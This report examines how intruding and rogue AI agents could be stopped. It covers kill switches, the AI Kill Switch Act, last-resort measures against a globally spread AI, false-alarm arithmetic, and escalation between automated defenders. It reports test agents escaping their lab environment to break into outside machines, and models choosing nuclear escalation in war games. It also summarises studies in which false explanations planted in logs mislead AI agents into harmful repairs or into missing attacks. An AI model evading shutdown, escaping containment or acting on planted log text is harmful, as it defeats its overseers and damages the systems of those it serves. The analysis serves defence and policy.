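Even an open model may run on a company's servers, where the company can cut off access. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets. During the attack, the malware queried Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for new commands. It reached Qwen through a service run by Hugging Face, which could have refused the requests. If attackers rent machines and run the model themselves, the cloud company can close their account, but only if someone traces the attack to it.

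An agent running on hijacked machines is harder to shut down. Each machine has an owner who can disconnect and rebuild it, but the owners may not know that anything is wrong, and an agent with copies on many machines can replace the ones it loses. The number of suitable machines is limited for now because a capable model needs far more memory than an ordinary office computer has, but this limit is weakening as smaller models improve.

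An agent that had to survive without an operator would also need money or stolen computing power, a way for its copies to communicate and a way to avoid detection. Each of these needs gives someone a chance to interfere. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, payment companies can freeze funds and owners can clean their machines. But none of them could shut down the agent alone, and arresting the person who started it might change nothing. The test agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were different because they ran on machines that their developers controlled.

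Closing accounts elsewhere will do little if malware carries its own small model or needs little contact with the outside. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to build such malware. But the victim may lawfully delete a program that runs on the victim's own machine. If the agent runs on somebody else's machine and nobody will stop it, the victim can only end the agent's access and keep it out.

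### Making operators easier to reach

Several proposals would help a victim find the right party sooner. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an agent identifier as a lasting credential attached to an agent's traffic, which the receiving system can check cryptographically. If an agent with an identifier misbehaved, the victim could start its search there. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to agree on a common standard before companies settle on incompatible ones, and to require or reward its use in critical infrastructure.

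A laboratory could have its network label all traffic from its tests, so that an escaped agent would be identifiable whether or not it cooperated. But the July agents got out by a route OpenAI had not foreseen, and the labelling might not have covered that route.

Internet addresses and domain names have abuse contacts, but agents have no equivalent. Providers can also struggle to reach victims, as Anthropic did with one of the organisations its models had broken into. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for companies that supply agents to report threats to each other. They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers, cloud companies and others would pool evidence and coordinate responses. In a case like the Mexican one, the providers could then close the attackers' accounts at the same time.

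An exchange would have to handle AI-written reports. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws swamped programmes that pay people for finding software bugs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem has largely passed, citing the open-source project curl, which now receives more reports of confirmed flaws than it did before AI. Abuse teams might be swamped in the same way before any such improvement, and a host that receives hundreds of mistaken complaints a day will be slow to act on the correct one.

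Other measures help the operator stop its agent once a victim has contacted it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, explains that companies also ask AI suppliers for shutdown clauses in their contracts because they can no longer shut down software that runs on someone else's machines. These clauses protect a supplier's customers, but not the victim of an intruding agent, who has no contract with the agent's operator.

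### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the government order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack.

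Their other example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law. So the government can already force a model offline in some circumstances, but by using a law written for another purpose.

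The bill applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or suspend a particular account. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

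- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this does not suspend the order, and it can go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

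The July attack fits the definition of loss of control, but an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out of that environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The main model was also not available to customers. The 2025 espionage campaign might not qualify either, because the agents did what the people directing them wanted.

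Victims would gain little directly. They could ask the department to act but could not demand a shutdown, and a company could lawfully wait two weeks to report an attack, even if it had ended within days. Victims would benefit mainly from the requirement that large providers build and maintain the means to stop an agent quickly.

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the proposed switch to a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. It argues that attackers would target the switch, that foreign customers would avoid American models, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. The comparison with the chip is weak for models that run in the provider's own data centre, since the provider can already turn those off. Misuse is a more serious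 worry, because a mistaken order or an intruder with access to the controls could stop a model that hospitals and power companies rely on. The bill requires the department to consider this risk when it writes the rules, and suggests moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also opposes the bill, and Bhargava expects objections to the cost.

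Lieu concedes in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which are the hard case. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, could affect them. It would make AI chips run only with a valid licence, so whoever issued the licences could cut off an agent's computing power whatever model it used. Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering and that the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence.

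In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

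### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, examines what the United States could do if ordinary shutdowns failed completely. Vermeer assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The paper considers only measures that might work worldwide and that one country could take quickly by itself.

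| Measure | Main doubt | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Buildings shield equipment, and covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions | Lasting power failures; nuclear-armed states might take it for a first strike and retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | It has too many routes and owners, many of them outside the United States | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure |
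| "Digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | The rogue AI might adapt faster and wipe them out | They would occupy other people's machines and might be hard to remove |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI | It might need so much independence that people could not control it | It could become a second rogue AI |

Shutting down the internet, for example, would be hard for one country to do alone. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's central directory of names have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut much of it down. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also connect by numerical address instead of by name. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading, and people would then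 have to remove it from each machine without the internet to coordinate the work.

Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other measures, though still speculative. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal. This advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter/killer AI under control. But using such a tool would be hack-back on the largest possible scale, which makes it a poor model for a company that wants to stop an agent from stealing its data.

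Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is essential and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but judges that they would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify specific targets. For an agent like those of July 2026, the useful planning is much more modest. A company can find out now who at each of its cloud and AI suppliers can suspend an account on a Saturday night.

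## How likely is an automated defender to hit the wrong target?

Almost any response to an intruding agent, from a blocked login to a strike abroad, can hit someone innocent. An automated defender can mistake harmless activity for an attack, or it can recognise a real attack but trace it to a machine whose owner knows nothing about it. The first mistake is common because attacks are far rarer than harmless activity, so even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

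### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The share of people who have the disease is its base rate, and overlooking it is called the base-rate fallacy.

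Axelsson then imagined a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless events would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

This table applies the same arithmetic to a larger network, using invented numbers. The network has a million sessions, 100 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Seventy percent of the hostile sessions come through innocent people's machines.

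| Kind of session | Sessions | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile, from the attacker's own machine | 30 | about 30 |
| Hostile, through an innocent person's machine | 70 | about 69 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

The detector raises about 1,100 alarms, and 99 of them, about 9%, are correct. Only about 2.7% of all the alarms point to a machine the attacker owns.

A better detector raises fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the attacker owns the machine. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, about half of its alarms would be right, but only 15% of all alarms would point to the attacker's own machine. If it raised no false alarms, that share would still be only 30%. To do better, the defender would have to find out who owns each machine and whether the owner is involved, which its logs rarely show. In July 2026, the nearest machine Hugging Face could have struck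 was an innocent customer's container.

Axelsson expected that a security officer who received so many false alarms would start ignoring them. Ignoring alarms is bad for security, but it protects people who are wrongly accused. In the example above, software that acted on every alarm would take about 1,000 wrongful actions.

Axelsson assumed the base rates, and the detectors in the paper are more than 25 years old. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour raised far too many false alarms, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate. Newer systems can combine more evidence. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a team of AI defenders, gives the example of a certificate request, a login event and a connection to another machine that each look harmless alone but together form an attack. An intruder that takes thousands of actions, as the July agents did,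 gives the defender many chances to notice such a pattern.

A second check can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are false. Suppose it confirms 99% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 98 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so about 91% of the remaining alarms would be true. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that requiring a second check before disruptive actions cannot make wrongful ones more frequent under normal conditions. This follows because the defender then acts only when both checks agree. But the improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes, and two language models that read the same misleading log may well make the same mistake.

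Some mistakes are also systematic. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a program renames files in bulk on an important server as part of a data migration that the company has approved. Bulk renaming is typical of ransomware, so the defender isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the program's account, which takes a customer-facing service offline. The defender would make the same mistake at every migration until someone gave it the schedule.

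### When is the risk of a mistake worth taking?

It can make sense for a defender to act on a 10% chance of being right if a mistake would do little harm and a missed attack would do a lot. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains a rule that Pauker and Kassirer developed for making that choice.

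Let p be the probability that the defender has the right target, B the benefit of acting against the right target, and C the harm of acting against the wrong one. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain exceeds the loss when p is greater than C/(B + C).

The next table applies the rule to the invented network, with a benefit of 20 for either action.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed | Probability in the example |
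| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block a session | 1 | about 5% | about 9% |
| Strike a machine outside the network | 100 | about 83% | about 2.7% |

The defender should block the session even though the block will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Blocking and striking also depend on different probabilities. A block is right whenever the session is hostile, even if the attacker is using an innocent person's machine, because it only shuts that machine out of the defender's network. A strike is right only if the machine belongs to the attacker. In this example, even if the detector raised no false alarms, the machine would belong to the attacker only 30% of the time, far below the 83% needed to justify a strike.

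*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) applies similar reasoning to automated defence. It gives a simple scan of the network a damage score of 2 and the response a score of 5, so the defender should only record the scan. An intruder gaining full control of a machine scores 100 for damage and the response scores 40 to 60, so the defender should act. The paper also adds a penalty for treating a lawful user as an intruder. This penalty can be as high as the damage score for an attack that takes the service offline, because the user loses the service either way.

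The harm from a mistake can vary a lot, even for a single type of action. *BlueSTAR* recommends blocking a privileged account at the first sign of misuse, before the worst outcome is certain. But it makes an exception for the main administrator account on a Windows network. Other programs may have that account's password stored in their settings, and staff need the account to recover the network after an attack. A defender that gave every account block a penalty of 1 would badly underestimate the harm of blocking this account.

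### What the rule leaves out

The threshold rule compares acting now with doing nothing. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe it as a rule for cases where no further test is available, but a defender can often wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that defenders sometimes wait after a first alarm to see whether more follow. Waiting makes a mistake less likely, but it gives a real intruder more time unless a rate limit slows the intruder down.

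A defender can also block an intruder, and after it has done so, a strike is worth only the benefit it adds. If the block achieved 18 of the 20 points of benefit, the strike would add at most 2, and the defender would need to be 98% sure of its target to justify the strike. This is a strong practical argument against strikes, because a defender considering one has usually already had the chance to cut off access.

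The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. A strike benefits the company that owns the defender but may harm a stranger. A company that counted only its own losses could set C close to zero and justify almost any strike. Even a fair-minded company would find it hard to compare a stolen database with a morning of lost work at a clinic. Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to measure every harm in one unit usually give misleading results, and recommend comparing rough sizes instead. An unlawful strike would also remain unlawful even if the defender were nearly certain of its target.

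The probability itself may be wrong. A language model that reports 95% confidence may not be right in 95% of similar cases, so the owner has to compare its judgements with what later turned out to be true. A mistaken action can make that harder. In the tests described in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there, including any sign that the block had been a mistake. The simulated users also switched machines back on after the defender had turned them off, as real employees might well do, until the researchers disabled this behaviour.

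Finally, the rule counts C only when the defender has the wrong target. An action against the right target can also harm bystanders, as Microsoft's did in 2014, and that harm must be subtracted from B. If the harm is larger than the benefit, B is negative and no degree of certainty justifies the action.

### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP, a service run by the American company Vitalwerks, gives people a fixed internet name for a device whose address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. Criminals also used No-IP names to control computers infected with two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in June 2014 that Microsoft had detected these infections more than 7.4 million times in a year.

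On 19 June, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 of No-IP's domains, and the court agreed a week later. Each domain contained the individual names of many customers. Microsoft planned to answer all requests for these names itself, diverting traffic meant for the criminals' names and letting the rest through. It took over the domains on 30 June without having told No-IP about the case.

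Microsoft's servers failed to handle the ordinary traffic. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. The Register (2014) gives a lower figure, up to 4 million affected customers' systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counts just over 18,000 names that Microsoft had wanted to stop. The seizure cut off more than 250 other names for each of these.

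In a press release, No-IP (2014) described how this affected two customers. A student's newly published game stopped working and received bad reviews. A man who used cameras to check on his elderly father could no longer see him.

Microsoft said on 1 July that it had fixed the fault, but No-IP says many names still did not work. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last one the next day. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users got back online after nearly a week. On 9 July the two companies announced a settlement with confidential terms. Microsoft blamed the outages on a "technical error" and accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals. The companies agreed to permanently disable the names used to control the malware.

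The seizure disrupted the criminals, and Microsoft seems to have been largely right about which names they used. But it caused harm by taking control of whole domains to stop a small fraction of the names in them, when its equipment could not handle the rest. A defender that disables a shared server to stop one user risks harming the other users too.

No-IP says that a call to its abuse team would have been enough. Boscovich had written that security researchers repeatedly reported the abuse and that No-IP did too little about it. But according to the settlement statement, Vitalwerks acted immediately once Microsoft showed it the evidence. EFF accepts that there may have been a reason to keep the case secret from the criminals, but sees none for hiding it from No-IP, which could have warned the judge how many innocent customers it had.

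People at Microsoft made this decision. The company's lawyers and engineers had at least 11 days between filing the case and taking over the domains, and a judge approved the plan after hearing only Microsoft's side. An automated defender that acts within seconds has far less chance to find out who else depends on its target.

### Feeding a defender false evidence

The calculations above treat false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. It can send suspicious traffic that appears to come from a supplier, or work through a customer's machine, so that the defender cuts them off. If the attacker wants to disrupt the company, this may be enough.

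False alarms also make the true ones less useful. Suppose an attacker added 2,000 false alarms to the invented network. Only about 3% of all alarms would then be right, below the 5% needed to justify a block. The attacker would benefit whether the owner kept blocking, which would harm more innocent users, or stopped blocking automatically, which would leave the network less protected.

An attacker may also mislead a defender that uses a language model by writing false information in a log. The strongest published evidence concerns AI agents that keep computer systems running. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider with no special access could mislead such agents by causing errors on a public website and leaving a false explanation and a harmful "repair" in the logs. In 180 trials on three practice applications, using GPT-4o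 and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the harmful repair 90% of the time.

In a smaller comparison, none of the plain orders planted in the logs succeeded, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. The false explanations worked because they seemed to help the agent with its own task. Agents often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, which could make it more convincing to a person asked to approve the repair.

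Security agents can be misled too. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge artificial log entries, some of which contained text meant to make an attack look harmless. Averaged over all tests, the text succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. When the model classified entries without defences, false claims of authority led it to label 68% of the attacks harmless. When it wrote summaries, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded 96% of the time.

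Both studies used models that are now old, and Pasquini and colleagues found GPT-4.1 somewhat harder to mislead than GPT-4o. Neither study tested whether false evidence could make a defender attack an innocent party. The agents in the first study weakened their own systems, and the model in the second overlooked real attacks. Pasquini and colleagues expect their method to carry over to AI security centres. An agent that believes a false explanation of a fault might also believe a false account of who caused it, but this needs testing.

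The most successful defence in these tests is a filter built by Pasquini and colleagues. It identifies in advance which parts of a log outsiders can write, and replaces that text with neutral labels before the agent reads it. With the filter on, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. The filter can miss text in an unexpected format, and it does not help if an attacker has tampered with the agent's tools.

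This defence suits routine maintenance better than security. An agent repairing a website rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed, but for a security agent, those words may be the evidence of the attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the visitor's text but separating it from the facts the cloud provider recorded. The defender would link events using only the provider's facts, and the model would receive the visitor's text marked as data that it must not obey. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking alone reduced the average attack success rate only from 26.6% to 17.3%.

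A defender that ignored everything an attacker wrote could still blame the wrong party, because an accurate log entry can be misleading. In July, a log entry showing that the attack came from the container at Modal would have been accurate, but the customer renting the container was another victim.

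## Could automated responses escalate into a wider conflict?

An automated defender that strikes an innocent company's machine may meet another automated defender there. The second defender records an intrusion, and nothing in its logs shows that the intrusion was a response. If it also has permission to strike back, the two could keep attacking each other before anyone at either company has read an alert. There seems to be no public record of a conflict that started this way, so the worry is based on reasoning, analogies and simulations. States' past responses to cyberattacks are mostly reassuring, but people chose those responses.

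### How the loop would work

Suppose an intruding agent attacks a retailer through a server it has hijacked at a shipping company. Both companies have defenders that are allowed to act on other people's machines without asking anyone.

1. The retailer's defender traces the attack to the server, enters it and deletes the agent's tools.
2. The shipping company's defender had missed the agent. It now records a stranger from the retailer's network deleting files, and disables the machine the stranger came from.
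3. The retailer's defender records a second, more damaging attack from the same source. Its rules allow stronger measures against repeat attackers, so it floods the shipping company's network with traffic.
4. The shipping company's defender replies in kind. Its traffic also slows down other customers of the retailer's cloud provider, and some of them have defenders of their own.

Both defenders have followed their rules, and the intruding agent may have left after the first step.

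Whether the exchange dies out depends on g, the average number of new strikes that each strike provokes. If g is below 1, a single strike leads to 1/(1 − g) strikes in total, which is 2 if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the number of strikes tends to grow with each round until somebody intervenes or the machines stop working. Shared machines make this growth more likely. If a strike disturbs five tenants and each has a 30% chance of striking back, g is 1.5.

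Automated responses can escalate in a loop only if both sides can act outside their own systems, both respond without a person's involvement, and they have no shared channel for discovering their mistake. Hugging Face and OpenAI resolved the July 2026 case by talking to each other, but that is too slow to stop two programs that exchange strikes within seconds.

Escalation stops if a defender takes only internal measures. If the retailer's defender had only refused the connection and revoked the stolen password, the shipping company would have seen some failed connections, which no sensible rule treats as an attack. Only one side needs to show this restraint, because the other side's strikes then go unanswered. Two companies might still block each other automatically and lose business, but the blocking can't escalate further once the connection between them is cut. A planted instruction that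 makes an agent damage its operator's machine doesn't count as an internal measure, because the other side would experience it as an attack.

### What researchers expect

Csernatoni and Pawlak published *When AI Agents Attack* (Carnegie, 2026) three days before OpenAI's agents first took over an outside machine. They worry most about private companies that take part in government-backed operations, and think contractors and security firms may be among the first to use autonomous offensive agents. A victim might be unable to tell whether it faces a state, a company's experiment or a state hiding behind a company. An agent could also take an operation further than anyone had planned. The state would remain legally responsible, but the victim might struggle to prove it. Csernatoni and Pawlak want high-risk uses to require political approval and a documented risk assessment. These are possible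 risks, and they offer no case in which one led to a wider conflict.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, uses "escalation" to mean the spread of attack capabilities. It describes a cycle in which defenders and adversaries race to deploy AI agents. Operators don't trust the agents because they are opaque and easy to manipulate, so organisations hold back and policymakers don't get the experience they need to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which puts defenders under pressure to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original problems.

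That cycle could explain why an army or a company might switch on automatic counter-attacks too early, though the paper does not discuss two defenders striking each other. The paper relies on the judgement of four researchers who met weekly for three months and reviewed the literature. They call their analysis interpretive.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents reacting to each other can produce feedback loops that none of them would produce alone. Testing each agent separately won't reveal these loops, so a security company would need to test its defender against other defenders as well as against attackers.

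### Runaway prices

Automatic systems have already amplified each other's actions in markets. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other undercut the first by a fraction of a percent. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually passed $23 million.

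The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was far more serious. US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, a fund manager's program had begun selling stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The exchange's safeguard then halted futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

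A conflict between automated defenders could be harder to stop and undo than the crash was. The futures traders shared an exchange that could pause them all at once, and stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No operator could pause the whole internet, and a deleted database with no backup can't be restored. But defenders may also be able to avoid escalation more easily, because they can protect their owners without striking other machines, whereas trading programs have to react to each other's prices in order to trade. The crash shows that fast automatic systems can amplify each other without anyone intending it, but we can't infer from it how often defenders would.

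### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* magazine about the best-known plan for automatic counter-attack, an NSA program called MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), it would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Older programs could already do this, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

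Snowden objected that attackers often work through computers in other countries and can fake where an attack comes from. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes an example in which someone in China makes an attack look Russian, and the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure agreed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers*. He thought MonsterMind might hit hijacked computers that belonged to Americans or their allies.

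The NSA declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek. The public knows of MonsterMind only through Snowden, and it is unclear whether the program was finished or ever attacked anything. But as described, it could automatically strike systems outside its own network, so it and a similar system run by a rival state could have kept triggering each other. International law also generally requires a state to establish that another state was responsible before taking countermeasures, and a traffic pattern doesn't establish that.

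### Language models in war games

If the defender is a language model with some freedom to choose its response, its tendency to escalate also matters. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries, with a cyberattack as one of the starting situations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

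Newer models were not more cautious. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but much more aggressive when it had a deadline. Developers have since released stronger models, which may play differently.

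These games are weak evidence about network defence. The models were supposed to prevail in a crisis and had the option of using nuclear weapons, which no company's defender has. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. The effect of the deadline is the most relevant finding, because an automated defender always works under time pressure. It would be easy to test whether a model given five minutes to contain an intruder chooses harsher measures than one given an hour.

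### Does the threat of retaliation prevent attacks?

Supporters of automatic counter-attack can reply that attackers will avoid a defender they fear, so fewer exchanges will begin. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, worked out when this holds if the defender can't be sure who attacked.

Their mathematical model has one defender and several potential attackers. The defender receives an imperfect signal, estimates how likely each party is to be guilty and retaliates if the probability is high enough. Each potential attacker weighs its gain from an attack against how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. Only this increase deters, so a country that expects retaliation whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

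If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others also attack more. Wolitzky told MIT News that habitually retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

Better information usually helps the defender in this model, but not always.

| What changes | Attacks | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defender detects more attacks and identifies the attackers correctly | Fall | Attackers expect more retaliation |
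| The defender has fewer false alarms | Fall | Each alarm is stronger evidence, so the defender acts on it more often |
| The defender no longer notices some attacks that it used to blame on the wrong party | Fall | The remaining evidence against that party is more reliable |
| The defender detects more attacks but confuses the attackers | Can rise | Suspicion is spread so thinly that the defender retaliates less |
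| The defender finds firm proof in some cases where it already retaliated | Can rise | Attacks that lack the proof now look like false alarms |

The last row is the most surprising. In an example with invented numbers, the United States retaliates two times in three when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack. The United States then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of the attacks. When the code is missing, the alarm is less convincing, so the United States retaliates only one time in three. North Korea responds by taking 33% of its opportunities to attack.

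In the model, a defender that is readier to retaliate suffers fewer attacks, and one that can commit to a policy in advance does better still. But the best policy can mean retaliating less after a weak signal. In another example, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either a weak or a strong signal, while one that can commit in advance does best by retaliating three times in four after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Software that follows a fixed rule is one way to commit, so the model gives automatic retaliation some support, but only when the evidence is strong, and a defender rarely has strong evidence within seconds. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate.

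Gaining a weapon milder than the ones it already has can also make a defender deter attackers less, because it may be tempted to use the new weapon in place of a stronger one. For example, a state might launch a quick automatic strike on a server when it would otherwise have responded with sanctions or force.

The model's main gap on escalation is that it ends after the first retaliation, so an innocent party that the defender hits by mistake cannot strike back. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if it could, it might trace the strike correctly and retaliate, spreading the conflict, or it might not know who hit it and do nothing. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for general readers, the same three scholars warn that answering every cyberattack risks hitting the wrong party and could lead to a catastrophic conflict.

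Snowden told *Wired* a story that fits the second possibility. In 2012, NSA hackers reportedly disabled a central router in Syria by accident and cut off much of the country's internet. The Syrians focused on restoring the connection and seem not to have looked hard for a culprit. This is only an anecdote, which Snowden had heard from an intelligence officer.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom escalated

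Many scholars of conflict think the danger of escalation in cyberspace is overstated. Valeriano and Maness (2014) counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used such attacks against each other, and most of the attacks were minor. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems. The crisis did not grow into a war, and the cyberattack may have helped by giving the president a less violent way to respond.

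Hacking has occasionally led to military force or come close to it. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat directly with military force. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the hacking did not start the fighting. In 1998, someone broke into US military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

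Borghard and Lonergan (2019) offer several reasons for this restraint. Gaining access to a well-protected target takes time, so a state often can't quickly answer an attack in kind. The damage is usually limited and hard to predict. Because operations are secret, a government can also ignore an attack without looking weak. Attackers have reason for caution too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the risk of escalation among defenders' advantages.

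Automation weakens some of these restraints. AI agents need much less time to gain access. In the UK AI Security Institute's December test, a model broke into a well-protected network in just over five hours. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that a shortage of skilled operators often limits today's operations, and expects autonomous agents to remove that limit. Automation's largest effect would be to remove the option of doing nothing. In 1998, officials had time to discover that Iraq was innocent, but a program set to disable the source of an attack would have struck the computers in Abu Dhabi long before then.

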